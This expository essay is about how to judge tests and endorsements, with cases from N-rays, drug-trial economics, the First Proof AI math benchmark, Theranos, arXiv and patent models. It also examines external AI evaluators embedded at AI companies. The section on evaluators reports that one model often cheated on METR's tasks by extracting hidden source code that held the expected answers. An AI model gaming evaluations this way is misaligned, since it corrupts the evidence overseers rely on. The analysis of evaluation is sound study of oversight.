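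The trial showed that the vaccine worked, which was nearly all a farmer needed to know to decide whether to vaccinate a flock. It did not show how the vaccine was made, so scientists learned almost nothing about whether oxygen weakens bacteria or whether Toussaint deserved some of the credit. An antiseptic vaccine that worked would have left the same sheep alive. To test the method, the society would have had to ask Pasteur for his recipe and have someone else prepare the vaccine from it.

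### The missing prism

Belief in René Blondlot's N-rays, a form of radiation that doesn't exist, lasted as long as it did partly because people in his own laboratory ran the apparatus and judged the results. The rays were supposed to make a faint light slightly brighter. Observers sat in a dark room and decided by eye whether it had brightened, and they knew when it was meant to.

During his visit in 1904, Robert Wood secretly removed the aluminium prism that was supposed to bend the rays and spread them out. An observer moved a thin luminous strip across their path and called out the positions where it glowed more brightly. The observer kept finding the bright places where they had been before. Without the prism, real rays would have gone straight on, so those readings should have disappeared.

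Wood described the visit in a letter to *Nature*. The French researchers believed that a steel file gave off N-rays and that holding it near the eyes made a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood of the same shape, and the clock face remained just as clear. He also made similar checks on other experiments.

A dozen honest witnesses in Blondlot's laboratory might also have seen the light brighten, because they would have shared his expectations. Wood's test was more useful than their testimony would have been, because only he knew whether the prism was there. The *Revue scientifique* later proposed a test that needed no trickery, in which Blondlot would say which sealed boxes held a metal that was supposed to emit N-rays and which held lead. He declined, saying that the phenomena were too delicate. A refusal like that is weaker evidence against a claim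 than a failed test, since some real effects are delicate, but a claimant who believes in an effect and can measure it should usually welcome such a test.

### When a false claim is still worth testing

No penalty would have deterred Blondlot, because he expected to be right. Someone who suspects that their claim is false will compare the cost of taking the test with the chance of getting lucky. A test deters such claimants if

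chance of passing by luck × reward for passing < cost of trying

Suppose a company has a drug that it knows is useless. A clinical trial costs $20 million, approval would be worth $1 billion, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing the regulator's test. The expected payoff from a trial is 2.5% of $1 billion, or $25 million, so the company would make an average profit of $5 million by testing the drug.

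Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, turns this condition into a rule for choosing how strict a test should be. The permitted chance of passing by luck, which statisticians call the *level* of the test, should equal the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. Here that is 2%. At any higher level, some companies will find it profitable to test drugs they know to be useless. A lower level isn't needed to deter them, and it makes effective drugs more likely to fail. For a $20 million trial, the rule gives:

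| Value of approval to the company | Highest level that deters a useless drug |
|---|---|
| $133 million | 15% |
| $400 million | 5% |
| $1 billion | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% |

Tetenov estimates that deterrence requires a significance level of around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before approval. The usual 2.5% is much stricter than that. But the required level depends on the reward, so a standard that would deter most companies may not deter one that expects an unusually profitable drug.

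A strict test can also deter people from making good claims. Suppose an effective drug for a rare disease would earn its maker $30 million and has an 80% chance of passing a $20 million trial. The expected reward is $24 million, which is more than the trial costs, so the maker runs it. If a stricter standard cuts the chance of passing to 60%, the expected reward drops to $18 million and the maker abandons the drug, even though it works.

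In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) point out that a lower standard of evidence encourages companies to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. The effect can be abrupt. Suppose companies have 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and know which are which. Approval is worth $700 million, a trial costs $20 million, and for simplicity a working drug always has an 80% chance of passing:

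| | Level of 2.5% | Level of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from testing a useless drug | −$2.5 million | $15 million |
| Useless drugs tested | 0 | 900 |
| Useless drugs approved | 0 | 45 |
| Working drugs approved | 80 | 80 |

At the looser standard, 36% of approved drugs are useless. A regulator who studied past trials at the 2.5% level would have seen no useless drugs, and might have concluded that it was safe to relax the standard.

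Real companies are less certain about their drugs, and this weakens deterrence considerably. With the same figures and a level of 2.5%, a company that gives its drug only a 1 in 200 chance of working would still make a small expected profit from a trial. The threat of failure therefore removes only the most hopeless drugs, and the regulator must rely on the trial results to screen the rest. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that use private beliefs about their drugs to decide whether to run a trial. They show how a regulator can choose a threshold that balances rejecting good drugs against approving bad ones, and they compare the model with public data on drug approvals.

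Companies also differ in their tolerance for risk, the subject of *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024). A small firm that would go bankrupt after one failed trial might refuse a gamble with a positive expected profit. A large firm can spread the risk across many trials. If it tests 100 useless drugs at $20 million each, and an approval is worth $1 billion, it spends $2 billion and can expect about $2.5 billion in return.

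Another way to deter weak claims is to make the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) objects that, under the usual system, a dishonest company's earnings are limited by the size of the market rather than the strength of its evidence. Bates and colleagues propose contracts in which a company pays for a trial and receives a licence that lets it earn more when the results are stronger. The contracts limit earnings so that, on average, a useless drug can't earn more than the trial cost.

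For example, a trial costing $20 million might have three possible results:

| Result | Chance if the drug is useless | Chance if it works | Most the company may earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 20% | Nothing |
| Good | 9% | 40% | $100 million |
| Excellent | 1% | 40% | $1 billion |

A company with a useless drug expects at most $9 million + $10 million = $19 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it stays away. A company with a working drug can expect up to $440 million. Dividing each possible payment by the cost of the trial gives 0, 5 and 50. These ratios are *e-values*, measures of evidence that average no more than 1 when the claim is false. A real company's earnings would be hard to cap this precisely, but a funder could apply the same principle by paying for a small study first and releasing more money as the evidence improves.

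### Twenty tries

If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If twenty laboratories each ran one honest experiment on the same false idea, and journals published only the successes, readers would probably see at least one.

The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the twenty tests would then have to pass at 0.25%, which brings the chance that at least one passes by luck back to about 5%. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that the full correction is appropriate for a regulator trying to deter false claims when research costs the same however many hypotheses a researcher tests, and that no correction is needed when the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

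Suppose any pass at the 5% level is worth $300 million. A separate trial of a useless drug costs $20 million and has an expected reward of $15 million, so a company would expect to lose money on each one. But if one $20 million trial can measure twenty outcomes, and a pass on any of them counts, the expected reward is about $192 million. A regulator should allow that trial only if the company names one outcome in advance or accepts a stricter standard for all twenty.

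This reasoning is about deterrence. A reader who sees one published success still needs to know how many times the researchers tried, because even sincere researchers may have made twenty expensive attempts. Researchers can also get extra chances within one experiment, for example by checking the results every week and stopping when they look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the contracts of Bates and colleagues to experiments that change as the data arrive.

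### First Proof

Companies that use AI to do mathematics can make many attempts cheaply and announce the best. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe the problems with such evidence, drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao. Besides leaving failures unreported, companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost. Outsiders also can't tell how much human mathematicians helped or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

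First Proof, a project started by university mathematicians, tries to deal with these problems by controlling the test. In February 2026 its organisers published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in a talk, so an AI system could search the internet freely without finding the solutions. The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form, which committed them to those answers, and released them about a week later (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*).

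The organisers had tried the questions on public models beforehand, giving each model one attempt. Tamara Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the models solved two of the ten, including one she had contributed. On her question, both models used a published technique that her own solution did not, and neither cited it. She suspected a common source because the two answers were so similar, and had to track it down herself.

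AI companies did better with their internal models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company attempted all ten problems and believed that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also expected its proof for problem 2 to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI disclosed how it had obtained the proofs. Its staff ran the model with "limited human supervision", sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts, which could make a large difference. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and an expert can always recognise a correct proof, the best of four attempts will be correct 76% of the time, but part of that success is due to the expert.

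First Proof's rules did not allow human mathematical help, but in February the organisers could not enforce them. They hadn't run the systems, had no complete record of what each participant did, and had not planned to grade the answers. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and it could be hard to tell how much work the AI had done alone. The February round was therefore much better evidence that the proofs existed than of who or what had found them.

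The organisers changed most of the arrangements for the second round:

| | February 2026 | Second round, May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | First Proof, on its own rented servers |
| Which systems could enter | Any, including secret ones | Publicly available models and published programs that call them |
| Time and attempts | About a week, with no limit on attempts | 24 hours, with no human help and one submission per problem |
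| Who judged the answers | Volunteers in an online discussion | 30 expert referees, two or three for each solution |
| What was published | Whatever participants chose | Solutions, referees' reports, costs and logs |

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes other precautions. The organisers identified each solution to the referees only by an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger. Problem authors could discuss their questions only with AI services that kept no record of them. In the first round, Google and OpenAI had stored the organisers' trial questions for days or weeks. Problem authors also had to write down in advance how hard their problem was and what was new about the solution, so that they couldn't call it easy after an AI had solved it. These estimates could still be wrong. Problem 1 had taken its authors several days, but one referee thought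 a specialist who knew certain recent papers could solve it in a few hours.

OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams entered three *harnesses*, programs that call AI models many times and have them check and improve one another's work. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was so confident an expert could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

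Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives a score of six to the best system, a harness called ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives it six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four or five, because some answers were on the borderline between minor and major revisions. The test used models available in May 2026 and problems that several other public models had failed to solve in shorter trials, so the scores don't show what proportion of all research problems AI could then solve.

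Journals also require more than correctness. On problem 2, several systems closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, the mathematician who had set the problem, and one adapted parts of it line by line without citing it. The referees passed that solution because the mathematics was right, although they thought a journal would probably have rejected it at once if a human had submitted it. Other solutions covered routine steps in great detail and hurried over the difficult ones. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, about a day and a half of expert time for each.

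By October the best systems had improved. The third round used ten new problems, and First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more than they had in the second, which puts their earlier scores at seven and five:

| | ProofCouncil | OpenAI's model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Second round (June 2026) | 7 | 5 |
| Cost of all ten problems | About $3,200 | $117 |
| Third round (October 2026) | 9 | 7 |
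| Cost of all ten problems | $1,888 | $36 |

Ten problems are too few for precise comparisons. A system that solves half of such problems in the long run has a 17% chance of solving seven or more out of ten. The two rounds also used different problems, so an easier set could explain some of the improvement, although both systems improved by the same amount and at a lower cost.

The third round introduced a penalty for wrong answers. In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, so it had reason to submit one for every problem. In October, scores ran from −1 to 1, and declining to answer scored zero. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely than not to be correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for the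 other three systems. Siege, an entry from Anthropic, declined five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. MerLean solved four of the ten, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved none. A referee therefore had better reason to expect a proof to be correct, even before reading it, if it came from Siege rather than Humanize.

First Proof's organisers have to know the answers in advance, which limits the test to problems that people have already solved. Adamczewski and Bloom instead chose 68 Erdős problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. They gave each AI system one attempt at every problem, with a $300 budget, and accepted only proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, also keeps a list of solutions from any source, and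 by 29 October that list included 17 of the 68 problems. The list leaves out failed attempts, so someone who saw only the list might think the systems much more reliable than the benchmark found.

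## Judging what an endorsement is worth

Hardly anyone will repeat the work of First Proof's referees, so people who believe the scores are mostly taking the referees' word for them. An endorsement lets an audience judge the endorser instead of the claim, which is often easier. It helps to ask five questions:

1. Could the endorser tell a true claim from a false one?
2. Was the endorser free to say no?
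3. Does the endorser lose anything if the claim proves false?
4. Is the endorser independent of the claimant?
5. Did the endorser judge the claim, or follow others who had already endorsed it?

An endorsement has a likelihood ratio, just as a test result does. If an engineer approves 80% of sound bridge designs and 20% of unsound ones, the engineer's approval has a ratio of 4. Approval from a friend who approves every design has a ratio of 1, even if the friend is the better engineer.

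### Three endorsements or one

Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 9, and three endorsers approve it, each four times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one. If each judged it separately, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 64:9, and belief rises from 10% to about 88%. If the second and third endorsers merely copied the first, they would have approved anything the first approved, so their support adds nothing. The odds are then 4:9 and belief reaches only about 31%, even though the audience still sees three signatures.

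Experts who copy earlier endorsements may be reasoning well. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert's private reading of it is right 80% of the time. Two experts have endorsed it, each after a favourable reading. A third has doubts after reading it, but two favourable readings outweigh one unfavourable one, so the third endorses it too, and so does everyone after that. A hundred endorsements may then provide only as much evidence as two readings. The first two readings will both be wrong for one false claim in 25, and such a claim can collect unanimous support.

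An editor can keep experts from influencing one another by collecting each verdict before they see the others. Asking endorsers what they checked also helps, because experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they all relied on one dataset from the claimant. If that dataset was falsified, three careful reviews of it may be worth little more than one.

### Theranos's board

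Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a machine that could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The company's board came to include two former US secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, as well as a former secretary of defense, two former senators and the retired general James Mattis. By 2014 investors valued Theranos at about $9 billion. The following year John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own machine and used ordinary commercial analysers for the rest. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

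Theranos's directors had reputations to lose, and nobody forced them to join. But finding out whether the machine worked meant comparing its results with a standard analyser's on the same blood, and few of the directors had any background in laboratory medicine. Bill Frist, a former senator, had been a heart surgeon, which is closer but still a different skill. If Holmes was equally persuasive either way, a board like this would have been about as likely to join whether or not the machine worked, so its endorsement had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question.

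Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at the company and warned him in 2014 that the machine was failing its quality checks, but Shultz believed Holmes.

In 2008 Shane Weber, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, reviewed Theranos's work and advised Pfizer against taking it further. Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, later gave investors a report that Theranos had written but that carried Pfizer's logo. She admitted at her trial that she had added the logo herself. A call to Pfizer would have exposed this. Anyone who receives an endorsement through the claimant should ask the endorser whether they gave it before relying on it.

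### A good record and an honest fee

An endorser who seems to deserve trust after being right many times may still be planning to deceive. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser who may be a friend, who wants the audience to decide well, or an enemy, who wants it to decide badly. The audience can't tell which, but after each decision it learns whether the advice was true. An enemy does well to tell the truth for a while so that the audience will believe a lie when more is at stake, even though that lie destroys the enemy's credibility.

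An adviser's good record is stronger evidence of honesty if an enemy would have been tempted to lie. Suppose an adviser who has told the truth ten times was equally likely at the start to be a friend or an enemy, and that a friend always tells the truth. If an enemy would have had a 10% chance of lying each time, the chance of ten true statements from an enemy is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the probability that the adviser is a friend rises to 74%. If the matters were so trivial that an enemy would have told the truth every time, the probability stays at 50%. Ten honest reviews of cheap microscopes are therefore weak evidence that a consultant will review a £50 million factory honestly.

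Even an endorser who never lies may reveal very little if the claimants pay for the endorsement. Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), using a model in which a single certifier can measure quality perfectly and chooses both its fee and how much to tell buyers.

Suppose the five battery companies from the disclosure example, one at each level from 1 to 5, can no longer prove their levels themselves, and a certifier offers to inspect their batteries:

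| What buyers learn from the certificate | Most profitable fee | Companies that pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact level | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| That the battery is level 3 or better | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Only that the certifier inspected it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row every company has a certificate, so a certified battery is worth the average, 3. Buyers assume that any company without one is at level 1. Refusing would therefore lower the value of a company's battery from 3 to 1, so all five companies pay 2 for a certificate, and buyers learn nothing. The certifier earns more than twice as much as it would by publishing exact levels, because the weakest companies also pay, which they would not do if the certificate revealed their level.

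Nobody in this example takes a bribe, and the fee is the same whatever the inspection finds. The result depends on buyers being very suspicious of a company that refuses certification, and on the certifier having no rivals. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure. Another remedy is for buyers to pay the certifier, since they have no use for an uninformative certificate.

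### A Nobel laureate and a novice

A well-known author's name can act as an endorsement of a paper. Jürgen Huber and five co-authors measured its effect in *Nobel and novice* (2022). Two of the six had written a finance paper together: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. A journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to referee the paper, and over 500 did. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

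The invitation itself could have affected who agreed to take part, since a laureate's paper attracts more volunteers. The figures below therefore come from referees whose invitation named nobody:

| Author shown on the paper | Referees who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

The text was identical, so the names alone changed the rejection rate by 42 percentage points. Referees rejected the paper more often under Inoua's name than with no name, perhaps because those who read the anonymous version imagined a more experienced author.

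Giving some weight to a name can be reasonable, though many people would call it bias. A referee can't check every calculation in a paper or see how carefully its authors collected their data, and a long record of sound work is evidence about the parts that nobody checks. Whether the referees gave the names too much weight depends on how often papers by laureates turn out better than papers by novices that read equally well. An experiment with one paper can't measure that, but the laureates' papers would have to turn out better far more often to justify 23% against 65%.

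Referees have good reason to ignore the author's name even if it is informative, because the editor usually knows it too. Suppose the odds that a paper is sound start at 1:9, and the author's name and a referee's careful reading each have a likelihood ratio of 4. An editor who combines the two gets odds of 16:9, or 64%. If the referee has already allowed for the name, and the editor takes the report as a judgement of the text alone and allows for the name again, the odds become 64:9, or 88%. The editor has then counted the name twice, which has the same effect as mistaking a copied endorsement for a new one.

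If a journal hides the author's name from referees, the editor gets their assessment of the paper itself and can decide afterwards how much weight to give the author's record. Hiding the name doesn't always work, because many authors post their papers online before submitting them. It is still worth trying for the sake of novices, who can't build a record if referees reject their papers for the lack of one.

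### Endorsement on arXiv

Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before any journal has reviewed them. Since 2004 a new author has needed an endorsement before submitting to a subject area. For years arXiv generally gave this automatically to anyone with an email address from a recognised university or laboratory. Since 21 January 2026 a new author has needed a personal endorsement from an established arXiv author in the field. An institutional address is now enough only for someone who already has a paper on arXiv in that field.

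A university email address was evidence that the university had enrolled or employed the author, possibly years earlier and in another department, but the university never saw the paper. If 90% of people with a serious first paper and 60% of people with a worthless one have such an address, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a colleague would endorse 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the colleague's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4.

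An arXiv endorsement is fair evidence that an author is a genuine participant in a field, but almost no evidence that a given theorem is true. arXiv tells endorsers that they are not acting as referees and needn't verify the work. It asks them to know the author or look at the paper, and to refuse if the author seems ignorant of the basics of the field or the paper doesn't belong there. Because the endorsement is for the author rather than the paper, it also covers later papers that the endorser may never see.

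Endorsers risk little. arXiv can take away their right to endorse, but readers don't see who endorsed whom, and its one-year bans apply to authors. The threat of losing the right is probably enough to deter most endorsers, who gain nothing from helping a stranger with a bad paper. It would not deter someone who sold endorsements and had no other use for the right. arXiv could give endorsers more to lose by printing their names beside new authors' first papers. Established researchers would then take more care, but they would also turn down more of the honest newcomers they didn't know, who already fare worst under the new rule.

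### Evaluators inside AI companies

An AI company that announces its latest model is safe has evidence it can't or won't publish. Outsiders must take its word or rely on someone they trust who has seen the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has filled this role for several companies, and the terms of its work have changed considerably since 2025.

Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that testers had to submit any planned publication to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would look only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any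 conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

A company's veto over an evaluator's reports can do harm even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator may soften its reports to get them published. Suppose an evaluator approves 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so a safe model is four times as likely to be approved as an unsafe one. If the company blocks every unfavourable report, that ratio still holds for the favourable reports that appear, but readers can no longer tell a blocked report from one that nobody wrote. Softening does more damage, because if half the evaluator's objections become approvals, it approves 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

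Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic gave up the veto, but it can require redactions within preset categories and decides what belongs in them. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives customer data, lawyers' advice and details of model architecture as examples of what may be redacted. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

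Three weeks later METR published its findings on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its best guess was about twice the earlier rate, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than it had announced. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

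So readers received a verdict with much of the supporting evidence missing. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish enough for other scientists to form their own view of the risk. Outsiders could then see which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to hire friendly ones. Without the evidence, readers have to judge METR by its circumstances and its record.

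In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This shows that METR can contradict Anthropic in print. Sobel's argument suggests some caution, since a mild disagreement is an easy way to look independent. Publishing a finding that Anthropic should stop training a model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

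*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is no check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes. The second point seems more serious, because METR and Anthropic have disagreed in public despite any social ties, but METR could not evaluate Anthropic's work without access.

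Evaluators can also depend on a developer for money. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. OpenAI promised in its 2025 statement that payment would never depend on an evaluator's results, but the fee in Lizzeri's model doesn't depend on results either, and the certifier still reveals nothing. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund it. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a financial interest in those businesses feeling safe.

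OpenAI announced its version in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both describe projects with a fixed subject and a fixed length:

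| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of print | What it can redact | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing contracts, 2025 | Anything it does not approve | Confidential information | Agreed for each test |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Nothing outright | Material in preset categories | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Findings that rest only on staff conversations, unless OpenAI attests to them | Confidential information, including evidence | Six people for four months, on whether models undermine human control |
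| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Results on models used only inside OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Six weeks, on OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access in September. Transluce says it isn't getting that access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which may make the models safer but gives the public little to rely on.

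The limits on scope matter at least as much as the redactions. A favourable report from Transluce will describe released models, and readers would be wrong to apply it to the models OpenAI uses internally. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on findings withheld from the public. OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay doesn't change the evidence, but a warning is much less useful after people have started using the model.

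Some of the new terms let readers learn from OpenAI's refusals. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. A reader who sees that refusal can draw much the same conclusion as a buyer whose battery supplier won't show its test records. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

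None of these terms helps if the evaluator can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In June METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% chance of success, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on the general trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

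## Deciding what a patent applicant must show

Patent examiners usually approve inventions they have never seen working. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, now usually 20 years from the application. In return, the owner publishes a *specification*, a description detailed enough for others to make the invention. Anyone can study the description immediately and use the invention freely once the patent expires. Biagioli (2006) points out in *Patent republic* that inventors would like to claim as much as possible and explain as little as possible. Patent offices therefore need rules about what applicants must show.

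### From working machines to written descriptions

In 1594 Venice gave Galileo a 20-year privilege, an early form of patent, for a pump that could supply twenty water spouts with the work of one horse. The document contains almost no other information about the pump, and the officials who recommended the privilege had seen neither the machine nor a model. They took little risk, because the privilege would lapse within about a year unless Galileo put the pump to work. A useless pump would have earned him nothing. But nobody could have built the pump from the document, so the public might have learned nothing from him.

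English patents originally had a similar purpose. The Crown wanted new industries, and inventors passed on their methods by training workers. Hewish (1986), in *Rex vs Arkwright, 1785*, found that by 1734 patents routinely required the inventor to file a written description and became void if the inventor didn't. At first nobody enforced this requirement strictly. Brennan (2020), in *Publication in the history of patents and copyright*, explains that these descriptions originally served to distinguish one patent from another.

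The judge Lord Mansfield gave patent specifications a larger purpose in 1778, in *Liardet v Johnson*, a dispute over a patented stucco. He told the jury that a specification must be one that "shall teach an artist, when your term is out, to make it". By "artist" he meant a skilled craftsman. Brennan thinks this changed the whole justification for patents, from bringing in new industries to publishing technical secrets.

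The cotton manufacturer Richard Arkwright lost a patent under this rule. His 1775 specification for machines that prepared fibre for spinning showed only disconnected parts, and some of the details were misleading. In February 1785 he still won a case against a neighbour, with the engineer James Watt among his witnesses. The question was whether an experienced workman could make the machines from the description. In June another court heard more witnesses, including some who said that the machines weren't new. The judge told the jury that the specification was not the full disclosure the public had a right to demand, and the jury found against Arkwright.

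Both courts relied on people's opinions about what a workman could do. They could have learned more by giving the specification to a workman who had never seen the machines and asking him to build one. Patent offices rarely run such a test, so a poor description may go unnoticed until a rival challenges it in court. The threat of losing the patent is still useful, because an inventor who has hidden a step has much more to fear from it than one who has explained everything.

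### American patent models

The first American patent law, in 1790, required a written specification with drawings or models. The *Patent Act of 1793* required a model only if the Secretary of State thought it necessary, though museums often say that inventors had to supply models from 1790 until 1880. For a new mixture, the inventor had to supply enough of the ingredients for an experiment.

The 1793 law also ended the examination of applications, so the government couldn't reject an invention that wasn't new. According to a Senate report quoted in *An Authentic Account of the Fire of September 24, 1877*, people copied machines on display in the Patent Office's model room, altered them slightly, and applied for patents in the next room. Congress restored examination in July 1836 and continued to ask for models. The office granted 625 patents in the first part of that year and 97 in the second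 half.

On 15 December 1836 the Patent Office burned down. American Heritage's *Vanishing Heritage* puts the loss at 7,000 models. The fire also destroyed the written records, and USPTO's *America's innovative history* reports that the office recovered only about 2,800 of some 10,000 earlier patents. (USPTO is the United States Patent and Trademark Office.)

The office's new building soon filled up. By 1844 the models were too crowded to classify, and by 1877 there were about 200,000, occupying the whole third floor of a building that had cost nearly $3 million. In September of that year another fire destroyed 87,000 models. Staff carried 211,243 original drawings out of the draughtsmen's rooms without losing one, and business continued almost without interruption, which is good evidence that the office no longer depended on its models.

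The models had been of some use. An examiner in 1877 compared the specification, the drawing and the model, and objected if they disagreed. A drawing may not show that two parts would collide, but someone making the parts will probably notice. A model also helped people who couldn't read technical drawings, and in at least one case after the fire, the office could replace a lost drawing by copying the model.

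Few patent models proved that an invention worked. They could be no more than 12 inches in each direction and usually did not operate, according to The Henry Ford's *The Patent Process*. Even a working model can mislead. If an engineer makes a bridge 100 times longer, wider and taller than its model, it weighs a million times as much, but the cross-section of its supports is only 10,000 times larger. Each square inch must therefore carry 100 times the load, so a design that is sturdy as a model could collapse under its own weight at full size.

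Models also burdened inventors. An application in 1877 cost $15, plus $20 if the office granted the patent. If a model-maker charged another $35, the total would double. A rich inventor with a bad idea could afford that more easily than a poor one with a good idea, so the expense would do little to separate good inventions from bad. *Technical Imaginaries* (2020) adds that inventors' lobbies strongly opposed the model requirement, partly because it excluded patents on pure processes, which have no parts to model.

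Examiners relied mainly on the fee as evidence that an invention was useful. According to the 1877 account, the office considered applicants the best judges of usefulness if they had enough faith in their inventions to pay the fee. Like other costly signals, the fee did little to deter inventors who were sincerely mistaken.

From 1870 the commissioner of patents could decide whether to ask for a model, and by 1880 the office had dropped the general requirement. It still required models of flying machines, which many people thought impossible, until the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

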